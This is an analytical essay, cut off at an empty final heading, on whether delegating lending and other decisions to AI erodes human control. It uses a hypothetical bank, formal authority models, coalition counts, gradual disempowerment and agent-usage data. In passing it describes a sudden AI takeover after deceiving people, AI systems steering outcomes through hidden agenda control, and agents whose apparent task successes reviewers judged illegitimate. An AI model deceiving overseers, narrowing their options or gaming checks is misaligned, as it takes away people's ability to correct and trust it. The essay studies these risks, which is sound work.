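# Does Delegating Work to AI Erode Human Control over Economic and Institutional Decisions?

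## Delegation, control and the question at issue

Delegation to AI means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person would otherwise handle. Companies, governments and individuals delegate jobs as small as drafting a letter and as large as deciding who gets credit. Researchers disagree about how much control people keep over the results. One hypothetical example is a bank that lends to small businesses and hands its lending over to AI in three stages.

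In stage one, an AI assistant drafts a credit report on each applicant. It pulls figures from tax returns and bank statements and summarises the firm's debts, but leaves the decision blank. A loan officer reads the draft, calls the applicant if something looks odd, and decides. The officer controls lending at this stage, but if the draft omits a debt, the officer will probably overlook it too unless they go back to the statements.

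In stage two the software ranks the applicants from safest to riskiest, and an officer approves or refuses each one. The officer can still refuse the firm at the top of the list and fund the one at the bottom, but may never do so. Officers still control lending if they open the files and sometimes depart from the ranking, but if they approve every applicant above a line, the ranking determines who gets a loan.

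In stage three an AI agent takes the applications, asks for missing documents, sets the interest rate and pays out the loan, and no officer sees the case. The bank's directors get monthly totals of loans made, money lent and payments in arrears. They can still shut the agent down. But if they decided that the bank should stop lending to firms that depend on a single large customer, they could no longer just tell the officers, as in stage one. They would have to change the agent's instructions and then find out whether its lending had changed, and the monthly totals do not separate out loans to such firms. The directors can stop all the lending but do rather little to steer it, so it is not easy to say who controls it.

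An AI agent is generally an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as sending messages or changing files, with little step-by-step instruction. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, uses the example of answering an email to explain how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot helps word the reply, while an agent can in theory receive the message, work out an answer and send it. The bank's drafting assistant works like the chatbot in this example.

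### Formal authority and effective control

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. Effective control is the practical ability to determine an outcome, including by refusing or changing it. The bank's directors hold formal authority over lending in all three stages, but effective control shifts considerably. How far it shifts depends on oversight, which means a person checks an AI system's work and has the power to stop or correct it.

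Aghion and Tirole (1997) gave this distinction its standard treatment in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, where they call effective control "real authority". They point out that shareholders have limited control over their board of directors, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals. The reason is that subordinates often have better information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, because overruling him without his information might lead to a worse choice. The subordinate then decides in practice, although the superior keeps formal authority.

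Their model makes the point exact. A superior and a subordinate must choose one project from several that look alike at first; for the bank, read one applicant to fund out of several. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e, and each must spend effort to raise that probability. B is the profit from the superior's favourite project. If the subordinate's favourite goes ahead, she expects only a fraction α of B, so α measures how well their aims agree. When the superior holds the right to decide, she picks her own favourite if she is informed, and otherwise accepts the subordinate's proposal if he has one. Before the cost of her effort, her expected profit is

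E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

If she gives the right away for good, the subordinate's choice stands whenever he is informed. He takes her suggestion only when she knows something and he does not:

e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B

With both probabilities held fixed, the first expression exceeds the second by E·e·(1 − α)·B. This difference is what the formal right to decide is worth to her, and it shrinks to zero as E does. Suppose an officer in stage two understands one file in ten, the ranking software has good information on nine in ten, and α is 0.8. The right to refuse then adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or a little under 2 percent of B. For an officer with the same job title and the same power to refuse who understood eight files in ten, it would add about 14 percent.

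Aghion and Tirole expect overload to be one way a superior slides from the second position to the first. A person with too many decisions to review has little time to learn about any of them and ends up endorsing many poor ones. An officer who must clear sixty ranked applicants in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. Urgency has a similar effect. Directors who wait for the annual report before taking an interest usually have to accept it as it stands.

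An uninformed superior can sometimes keep some control, though. In the model, she gives up all control only because the option her subordinate prefers is assumed never to lose her money. If it could, she can refuse to approve it until he produces evidence that rules out the loss, provided she can check that evidence. For example, a loan officer with no time to study the whole file can still insist on proof of the applicant's cash flow.

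Aghion and Tirole's model is also about people, and part of it fits software badly. A human subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, which gives the boss a reason to interfere less. Ranking software processes just as many bank statements when an officer keeps rejecting its list. More initiative from subordinates, one of the main benefits Aghion and Tirole find in giving up control, may therefore be weak or absent when the subordinate is a machine. The model's argument about information applies to software much more easily, because an AI system can get through more files than any officer.

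### When delegation adds to control

Delegation can increase control and does not in itself reduce it. If the owner of ten shops tries to run them all herself, each gets a tenth of her attention and the staff do roughly as they like. If she hires a manager for each, she no longer chooses the window displays, but takings, stock and staffing may well come closer to what she wants. Her control over results has then grown, provided that she can observe what the managers do, correct them and dismiss them.

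The same could be true of the bank. Human officers interpret a lending policy differently, and they judge less well on some days than others. An agent that applied the policy identically to every file might give the directors more control over lending than they had when forty officers each applied their own version.

Aghion and Tirole call the shop owner's arrangement "contingent delegation". (They use "delegation" alone more narrowly than is usual in discussions of AI, for a transfer of the right to decide that the superior cannot overrule.) Under contingent delegation, the subordinate needs no prior approval. The superior reviews the results and can stop the activity, but stopping it costs something, so she steps in only when leaving things alone would cost more. If replacing the bank's lending agent would cost $3 million, sensible directors will tolerate a flaw that costs them $1 million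 and act on one that costs $10 million. Tolerating the smaller flaw does not show that they have lost control. They have lost it if they never learn of the $10 million flaw, or if stepping in has become so expensive that they would tolerate that one too.

Stage three looks doubtful by this standard, because monthly totals give directors little to observe. Arrears appear months after the decision that caused them, and the totals never show which refused applicants would have repaid. Bank directors also saw little more than totals when people did the lending, but a branch manager read a sample of files, and officers complained when a policy made no sense. Using the agent removes these checks unless the bank replaces them, for instance by having people re-examine a random share of the agent's decisions each month. Two banks could therefore run identical software in stage three and keep very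 different amounts of control.

### From one bank to a whole society

If a single bank lost control of its lending, that would trouble its shareholders, its regulator and some of its borrowers. The larger worry is what happens when most institutions delegate to AI in the same way. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University, and his coauthors coined the term "gradual disempowerment" for this worry. Their hypothesis is that as firms, governments and individuals, each for good reasons, hand AI systems more of the work and decisions that people now handle, the economy, culture and the state come to rely less on human participation. This weakens both people's explicit means of control, such as votes and consumer choice, and the implicit influence they have because they are needed. Many separate, sensible steps could add up to a lasting loss of human influence over society that nobody chose.

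This is a scenario, not a measured outcome. The version of the paper for a 2025 machine-learning conference, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, is labeled a position paper, which means it argues a case. In an interview recorded in August 2025, coauthor David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, gave a 70 to 80 percent probability that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. That is a personal estimate, and a reader can take the mechanism seriously without accepting the number.

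Losing control in this sense is different from losing jobs. The bank in stage two could keep every officer and still leave the choice of borrowers to the ranking, or it could dismiss half of them and keep control by having the rest check files thoroughly. Employment matters to the wider hypothesis because an institution that needs people's work has a reason to listen to them, but counting lost jobs would not show who decides. Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, also reports a worry about human thinking and agency, beyond job displacement.

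Sudden takeover is a separate danger, in which an AI system with goals of its own acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage over people, perhaps after a period of deceiving them. Duvenaud argues that humans could lose control of the future even if AI systems faithfully follow their operators' goals, and the bank's agent in stage three might carry out every instruction it receives. One can therefore doubt that a sudden takeover will happen and still worry about a gradual loss of control, which is roughly Skorburg's position in *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026). He thinks today's agents are too unreliable for an acute takeover, at least for now, and that most routes to making them reliable involve rebuilding human work around what AI can do. This rebuilding worries him most. At the bank, it might mean application forms and procedures that suit the agent but that no officer could easily work with.

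A few people might also use AI to dominate everyone else. A chief executive who had the lending agent favour his friends and deny his rivals credit would have plenty of control over lending, but nobody else would have any. Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone gaining such power. The two problems can occur together, and a remedy for one may make the other worse. Giving the chief executive firmer command of the agent would stop lending decisions from drifting out of human control, but it would also make it easier for him to use the agent against his rivals.

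### Consumer agents in 2026

The question reached a wide public in the autumn of 2026, when consumers got their own AI agents. In September Meta launched Muse, an agent that can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) cites Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. That figure does not show how many decisions, if any, account holders delegate. OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots required a $100-a-month plan until 2 December, when OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20. Between Muse's launch and that change, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've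 never heard of*, which began with these assistants, introduced gradual disempowerment to a general audience.

Both companies require the user's approval at certain points. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The agent notices the drop, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Muse likewise waits for authorisation before it carries out a plan, and Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, describes a second agent, Sentinel, that helps to keep Muse from doing things online that the user has not approved. Sentinel is software checking software, so it does not count as oversight in the sense above, although it may help to enforce limits that a person has set. A user who approves a purchase is in much the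 same position as the loan officer in stage two, with the right to refuse after the agent has done the research.

The same three questions apply to the shopper, the bank and a whole economy. How much work and how many decisions have people delegated to AI? Does the delegation weaken their control over firms, markets and public institutions, or strengthen it, as a good manager strengthens an owner's control? Where control has weakened, could people take the decision back without more expense or disruption than they would accept? The answer to this third question, about reversibility, need not follow from the other two. A government might delegate a great deal and be able to undo all of it within a month, while a bank might be unable to take back a single delegated decision because its last officer who could judge a credit file had retired.

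## How to tell who controls a decision

An officer's signature on a loan shows who has formal authority over it, but not who has effective control. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to measure control when a group decides. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American nonprofit research institution. They start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, and add AI systems to the group. (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, use the same theory for the opposite purpose, to work out how people could control AI collectively.)

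### Counting coalitions

A decisive coalition is a set of participants who, when they agree, settle the group's choice whatever the others want. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits the idea to the economist Kenneth Arrow and formally defines a set of voters as decisive if, whenever all of them rank option y above option x, the group does too. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

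Suppose the bank sends its larger loans to a credit committee of five people, who decide by majority vote. Any three members who agree get their way, so every group of three or more is decisive, which makes 16 groups. Only the groups of three are minimal, because a larger group could lose a member and still win. Five people can form ten different groups of three, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions.

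Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The first is the distribution of decisive coalitions, which is even on the committee because each member belongs to six of the ten minimal coalitions. If the bank gave the chair a veto over new loans, only six minimal coalitions could approve a loan. The chair would belong to all six and each other member to three. The second metric is the size of the minimal coalitions, which is three on this committee and would fall to one if the chair decided alone. The third is their composition, or who is in them. On this committee, every member is human.

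Now suppose the bank replaces members with AI systems, one seat at a time, and keeps majority rule.

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Replacing people with AI members one seat at a time reduces the number of all-human coalitions unevenly. The first replacement removes six of the ten, although people still outnumber AI members four to one. After the second, the three remaining people can overrule the AI members only if they all agree. If they split two to one and the AI members vote together, the AI members decide the outcome. A bank that watched only for an all-AI majority would notice nothing until the third replacement, when the two remaining people could no longer decide anything on their own.

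This is one reason Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to track who makes up coalitions over years. A bank that gave a seat to software each time a member retired would make five small changes, none of which would necessarily look alarming.

### How people lose their place in the decision

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. In one, which they call human disenfranchisement, fewer people hold deciding roles. The bank might conclude that with good software a committee of three is enough, and later that the chair can decide alone. The minimal coalitions would shrink from three people to two and then to one. They would still be entirely human, so the change would show only in their size.

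In AI enfranchisement, AI systems themselves gain decision-making power, as they do in the table. The minimal coalitions there still have three members, but their composition changes.

Agenda control is influence over an outcome gained by choosing which options and evidence the decider sees. Suppose 60 firms apply for large loans each month, and the software forwards ten to the committee, whose five human members vote as before. There are still ten minimal coalitions of three, all human and evenly distributed, so none of the metrics has changed. But none of the other 50 firms can get a loan, even if all five members would have approved it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview from June, Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded.

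An analyst can correct the coalition count by treating the software as a participant. To approve a loan, the software must forward the file and any three of the five people must approve it. That gives ten minimal coalitions of four members each, all of which include the software. The number of all-human coalitions able to approve a loan has therefore fallen from ten to zero, the same as on a committee with three AI members. The software alone can refuse a firm. But the analyst can do this count only after learning that sixty firms applied and that software dropped fifty, and the committee's minutes would cover only the other ten.

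Software can also gain agenda control without hiding anything, by choosing the order of votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains the underlying puzzle, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Say the committee has money for one more loan, and a bakery, a garage and a clinic all want it. Two members rank them bakery, garage, clinic; two rank them garage, clinic, bakery; and the fifth ranks them clinic, bakery, garage. The bakery beats the garage by three votes to two, the garage beats the clinic by four to one, and the clinic beats the bakery by three to two, so no firm beats both of the others.

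If the software schedules the bakery against the garage first and then the winner against the clinic, the clinic gets the loan. If it starts with the garage against the clinic, the bakery gets it. If it starts with the clinic against the bakery, the garage gets it. Members who know the schedule could vote tactically, which would change the winner under each schedule, but the schedule would still determine the winner.

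Control over the evidence is harder to detect than control over the options, because every applicant may appear on the list and everything in the file may be true. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured this kind of influence by randomly assigning which way an AI agent leaned and checking how often experts went along with it. The experts did so 86 percent of the time.

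The count can also overstate AI's power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a man with no opinions of his own who adopts those of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three that votes by majority, he is always on the winning side, which makes him a dictator in Arrow's technical sense, although he leads nobody. Suppose the bank's one AI member always votes with the chair. It still belongs to six of the ten minimal coalitions, like every other member, but the chair has gained power because he or she now effectively has two votes and needs only one ally. Coalitions show whose agreement is enough to settle a choice, but an analyst needs other evidence to find out whose opinion the members were following.

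These gaps affect Moon and Boudreaux's recommendation that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes fields such as military applications and critical infrastructure. On a committee with three AI members, requiring at least one person in every decisive coalition would rule out the all-AI coalition but leave the nine mixed ones. With four AI members, the rule would give the one remaining person a veto, which is real protection if she reads the files. The rule would not address agenda control, because a committee of five people would satisfy any minimum even if software had cut down the list they were choosing from.

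### Is the end state irreversible?

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that monitors measure how far a society is from this state, which they treat as the point of irreversibility. The bank's original committee, with its ten coalitions, is far from it, but a lending agent that made every decision alone would have reached it.

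Social choice theorists studied this structure for decades without reference to AI. Arrow proved that a voting procedure for three or more options must have a dictator, which is a minimal coalition of one, if it always produces a consistent ranking whatever the members prefer, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options only by how members rank those two. Allan Gibbard later showed that loosening the consistency requirement a little allows only oligarchies, groups that get their way when they all agree and whose members can each block a choice. *Arrovian Juntas* (Eisermann, 2018) describes an oligarchy as "a unique minimal decisive set of voters", which is almost word for word the RAND end state. Majority rule escapes Arrow's result because it sometimes produces a cycle, as it did with the bakery, the garage and the clinic, and such cycles also let scheduling software pick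 the winner.

The definition doesn't require the last coalition to contain a machine. A founder who personally approves every loan is a minimal coalition of one, and many small lenders have probably started out that way. Her successors can set up a committee when she retires. Eisermann's classification also allows the single coalition to include every voter. A committee that needed all five members to agree before it could decide anything would fit the description of the end state, but it would be odd to say that its members had lost control. So the number of minimal coalitions means little unless we also know their size and members.

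The result also depends on what counts as one participant. Suppose the three AI members in the table's fourth row are copies of the same model. If each seat counts as a participant, the committee has ten minimal coalitions, only one of which is all AI. But copies that receive the same file and instructions will usually vote the same way, so it may be more realistic to treat them as one participant with three votes. That participant always outvotes the two people, which puts the committee in the end state. Even on a committee of two copies and three people, copies that vote together reduce the minimal coalitions from ten to four: the pair plus any one of the people, or the three people together.

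If the copies do act as one, whoever can alter the model may control the committee. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, includes a scenario in which people delegate more and more decisions to the same tools from the two leading AI companies, which gives the companies' owners de facto influence. In that case, some humans would have a great deal of control over many banks at once. But the bank might easily undo its own problem by replacing two of the copies with people next month, provided it could still find people able to do the job.

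The directors could also dissolve the committee. Suppose copies of one model hold all five seats. The committee has reached the end state, but the directors can vote at their next meeting to replace them with five people. That power lies outside the procedure the analyst measured. To judge whether people can regain control, the analyst would have to look at who can change the committee as well as who sits on it.

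Moon and Boudreaux have a reasonable answer to this, since their end state covers all choices. For a whole society, that could include choices about who sits on each committee and who may dismiss it. No outside body would then have the right to step in, so nobody could take back control under the existing rules without the coalition's consent. The coalition might consent, though, or people might ignore the rules and switch the machines off. We cannot estimate how likely either is by counting coalitions.

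Boudreaux gives three reasons in the interview why the end state could be permanent. The AI systems would have to decide to hand power back and might not. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And removing AI from all the institutions that had come to use it would be costly and complex. These reasons are plausible, but they are claims about machines, training and costs that don't follow from the mathematics. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise argue that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A claim that the loss is permanent needs further evidence that people have no realistic way to restore their influence.

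But they also accept that formal authority could remain after effective influence had disappeared. The directors might have the right to dissolve the committee and still be unable to run the bank without it. This is presumably why RAND advises organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making.

### Indicators that someone could collect

Most of the bank's loans never go to a vote, so there are no coalitions to count. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time and space they have to decide, and whether the AI's authority covers one task or many. He is more interested in the trends than in any single measurement. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a reason to focus on trends. In its formal model, a system that can only give advice gains control as its user stops second-guessing it, and the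 system's own answers affect how fast that happens. The results of a check at launch could therefore be out of date within months, even if the system was harmless at the time.

The bank could calculate its override rate from its own records, but the rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose officers rejected 8 percent of the software's recommendations in January and 1 percent in December. The software may have improved, or the officers may have stopped reading the files. To find out, the bank could ask experienced lenders to judge a random sample of December's applications without seeing the recommendations. If the lenders disagreed with the software on about 1 percent of the sample, the officers' low override rate would look justified, but if they disagreed on 8 percent, the officers were probably accepting recommendations without checking them.

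Time per decision is useful mainly for ruling out oversight. An officer who spends twenty seconds on a forty-page file has not checked it. But a recorded time of twenty minutes doesn't prove that the officer checked it, because the file may have been open while they were doing something else.

Scope of authority is the easiest of Boudreaux's indicators to establish, because the bank has to set the software's permissions. The bank can say whether the software may rank applicants, set interest rates or pay out money, and how much it may pay out. But permissions describe only formal authority, so the ranking software in stage two would have a narrow scope even if the officers always followed its rankings.

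Kulveit and his coauthors, who introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment, propose indicators for a whole economy, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the scale of AI spending without human supervision. The share of decisions would be hard to measure because someone would have to judge which decisions are major and who made them. If an AI system drafts a merger plan and the board approves it in ten minutes, a survey would probably record a human decision. Spending is easier to count because payments are recorded. At the bank, unsupervised spending would be zero until stage three, when it would equal the agent's entire lending, so this indicator would also miss officers who rubber-stamped the ranking.

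Some of this information already exists for coding, because Anthropic has studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, the longest stretches the agent worked without stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from users letting the agent do more, and not only from better models. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve the agent's actions automatically more often than beginners do, but also interrupt it more often, typically when something looks unusual.

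The interruptions suggest that at least some of these users had moved to what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, and were stepping in when it seemed worth the trouble. Someone who tracked only approvals would conclude instead that they were giving up control, so the bank would need both the approval and interruption figures for its loan officers too. Anthropic's data cover only one company's product, though, and programmers can often find out within minutes whether code works, while a lender may wait two years to learn that a loan was bad.

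No comparable public data series appears to track override rates or time per decision across banks, hospitals or government offices, or AI's share of major corporate decisions. Individual organisations may well keep such figures internally. Moon and Boudreaux note that existing AI evaluations test capabilities, safety and alignment, but not what happens to human decision-making. In June 2026, RAND was still developing "agency audits" to assess this.

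Even complete figures of this kind would leave out people who never had a say in the decision, such as the bank's borrowers. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes measuring each person's power to attain their goals, with allowance for limited rationality, mistaken beliefs and social norms. By that measure, an all-AI committee might increase the power of a baker whose loan five bankers would have refused, while reducing the bankers' own power. The calculation would need a model that predicts how the AI's actions change what each person can achieve. Such a model is difficult to train, whereas a coalition count for the credit committee needs only a list of members and the voting rule.

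## How much professional work AI now does

There are four ways to measure how much of the bank's lending AI does: its capability, its use, how long it works unsupervised, and its authority. Suppose that in tests the software judges 80 percent of credit files as well as an experienced officer. Officers use it on 60 percent of files, it works for three hours at a stretch before anyone checks its work, and it may approve loans of up to $20,000 on its own. Any of these figures can change while the others stay the same. The bank could buy more capable software and keep the $20,000 limit. The directors could also shift control over lending by raising the limit to $200,000, without any improvement in the software.

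### What AI can do in tests

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on work from 44 occupations. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute over 5 percent of American economic output and, within them, the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet, which takes an expert seven hours on average to produce.

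Other professionals from the same occupation judge the work on a 220-task subset. They see the request and rank two or more unlabelled products, which takes over an hour per comparison. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its product beats or ties the human one. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, scored 47.6 percent.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on freelance work. It uses 240 finished projects, most of them bought from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then judge whether its work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent in the 2025 paper met this standard on 2.5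 percent of projects.

The tests that produced the 47.6 and 2.5 percent figures include different kinds of work. GDPval leaves out tasks that need proprietary software, much unwritten knowledge or communication with other people, while the freelance projects include a lot of design, audio and video. The projects are also longer, with a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. Both papers date from October 2025, so AI progress between them cannot explain the gap.

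Project length matters because a client usually rejects a project if any important part of it is bad. Suppose a project has ten parts, an agent does each part well 70 percent of the time, and the failures are independent. If one bad part spoils the project, the agent delivers acceptable work 0.7¹⁰ of the time, or a little under 3 percent. The same agent would therefore score 70 percent on a test of separate parts but only about 3 percent on a test of whole projects.

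Researchers at MIT tested AI on thousands of workplace tasks, according to Bove (2026), *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*. They projected success rates of 80 to 95 percent on most of these tasks by 2029, but MIT FutureTech's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) specifies that success means work of "minimally sufficient" quality. A credit report could be minimally sufficient and still be worse than one an experienced officer would write.

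Developers have replaced the models in both 2025 papers several times since, so those scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. The evaluation group METR gives a better idea of the speed of change. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the agent's chance of success is roughly

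p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50 percent time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The parameter b sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026. It also reports METR's estimate that horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and said its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a limit the leading models had in effect passed.

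A 50 percent success rate is far below what most employers would accept without checking the work. If b were 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent would have a horizon of three hours at 80 percent and about seven minutes at 99 percent. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many additional, very short tasks. Failures also cluster on particular tasks. Among tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A supervisor who knew which tasks fell into each group could concentrate on the ones that go wrong.

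METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes illegitimate.

All three tests measure what work a person could hand over to AI, but they cannot show whether anyone has done so or on what terms. By design, they also leave an important part of control with people, because a person defines the task and writes it down beforehand. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context, leaving them to work out more of the task themselves.

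### What people use it for

Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, a regular series of reports on how people use its Claude models. Software sorts conversations with Claude into five types. Two count as automation, meaning that the user hands the task over. In a "directive" conversation, the user just gives an instruction, such as to translate a document. In a "feedback loop", the user might ask for an edit to an email and then for a more casual tone. The other three types count as augmentation, where the user works with Claude by refining something together, having it check their work, or asking it to explain something.

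On Claude.ai, the consumer website, automation and augmentation have stayed fairly close. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) classifies 45 percent of November 2025 conversations as automation and 52 percent as augmentation. In February 2026, the shares were 44 and 53 percent. Automation led only in the August 2025 sample.

Businesses hand over more work, and many use Claude through its API, which lets their own software send requests without anyone typing them. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77 percent of business API use as automation, compared with about 50 percent of use on Claude.ai. The API share had fallen sharply by February 2026, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows get classified. Anthropic (2026) explained in March that coding had been moving to the API and that Claude Code splits a job into many small requests,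 each of which gets its own label. The fall does not mean that companies had taken work back.

This movement also makes the steady figures for Claude.ai misleading. If the people who delegate most leave the website for a coding agent, its automation share can stay flat while delegation grows overall. The June 2026 edition of the index supports this reading (Anthropic, 2026). It rated how much people left Claude to decide on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. The median Claude Code session that produced a blog post or article contained one human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one.

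The index's distinction between automation and augmentation is a weaker measure of human control than it appears. A loan officer who types "summarise this firm's debts", reads the answer and makes up her own mind has automated a task but still made the decision herself. If she discusses whether to lend over a dozen exchanges and then follows Claude's recommendation, the conversation counts as augmentation, although Claude may have determined the outcome.

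The figures also cover only one company's customers. Personal use made up 42 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February and coursework 12 percent, so at most 46 percent were for work. Anthropic estimates that 49 percent of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude, but this counts the kinds of task that appear in its data, not how much of the work is done with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) adds that Anthropic has an interest in presenting its technology as revolutionary.

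### Inside firms

National statistics give a broader but cruder picture. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) cites figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7 percent in 2023 to 20.2 percent in 2025 in countries with data. Surveys of workers produce higher numbers. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports that about half of American workers said they used AI in January 2026.

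Both could be right, even for the same country. If one firm has 910 employees, nine others have ten each, and only the large one uses AI, then 10 percent of firms use AI but 91 percent of employees work for a firm that does. Employees also use AI that their employer has not adopted. *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes an MIT study in which workers at more than 90 percent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, often without approval, while only 40 percent of the companies had official subscriptions. An employee who pastes a contract into her own account delegates work that her employer never authorised and cannot oversee.

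In a study for MIT's Working Group on Generative AI and the Work of the Future, Armstrong and Shah examined how companies use AI. Between 2023 and 2025, the group interviewed people at more than 20 companies in healthcare and life sciences, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. It found that the companies used AI mainly to address three problems: near-routine tasks that kept skilled staff from harder work, questions that otherwise required finding several in-house experts, and the long time beginners need to learn a complex job.

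Across these uses, workers moved from carrying out a task to supervising it. Some customer service representatives, for example, oversaw a bot's conversations with customers instead of talking to customers themselves. Armstrong and Shah compare this to machinists who stopped operating a mill by hand and began watching a computer program run it. They found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. Some tools were meant to let less experienced people do a task, while others required at least as much expertise from the supervisor as before.

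At a large insurer that Armstrong and Shah call Lambda, staff proposed more than 300 uses of AI in 2023, and about thirty became live applications. A "responsible AI committee" reviewed the proposals for their financial impact and their fit with regulations and the company's principles. People at Lambda therefore controlled which tools went into service. It is harder to learn from interviews whether they controlled the tools' output afterwards. Many of the interviewees were managers, not the staff whose jobs had changed, and a manager may describe a job as supervision without knowing how closely anyone checks the output. Most of the companies were also large and long established, and the interviews ended before the agents of 2026 arrived.

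### How long it works unsupervised

In METR's measure of AI agents, a 12-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster, and METR rejects the common reading of the horizon as the time an agent can work alone. Usage logs are better evidence of that. In the Claude Code data, for example, the longest uninterrupted stretches grew to over 45 minutes.

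Another measure is the total time that agents work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) covers the company's own staff, who are probably among the heaviest users of agents anywhere. By August 2026, the agents they ran interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Agents can reach that ratio without any of them running for long without instructions. A person running six agents at once, each stopping for instructions every ten minutes, would get a request every 100 seconds on average.

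Something like this seems to be happening at Anthropic. In *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that waiting for human input accounts for 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions there. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to track their agents and by monitoring the agents' work in bulk. These tools may relieve the overload that Aghion and Tirole describe, depending on what they bring to employees' attention.

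Long unsupervised runs do not necessarily threaten human control, however. An agent could spend a whole night converting the bank's old loan files to a new format without making any important decisions, while another could refuse a loan application in two seconds.

### Software and law

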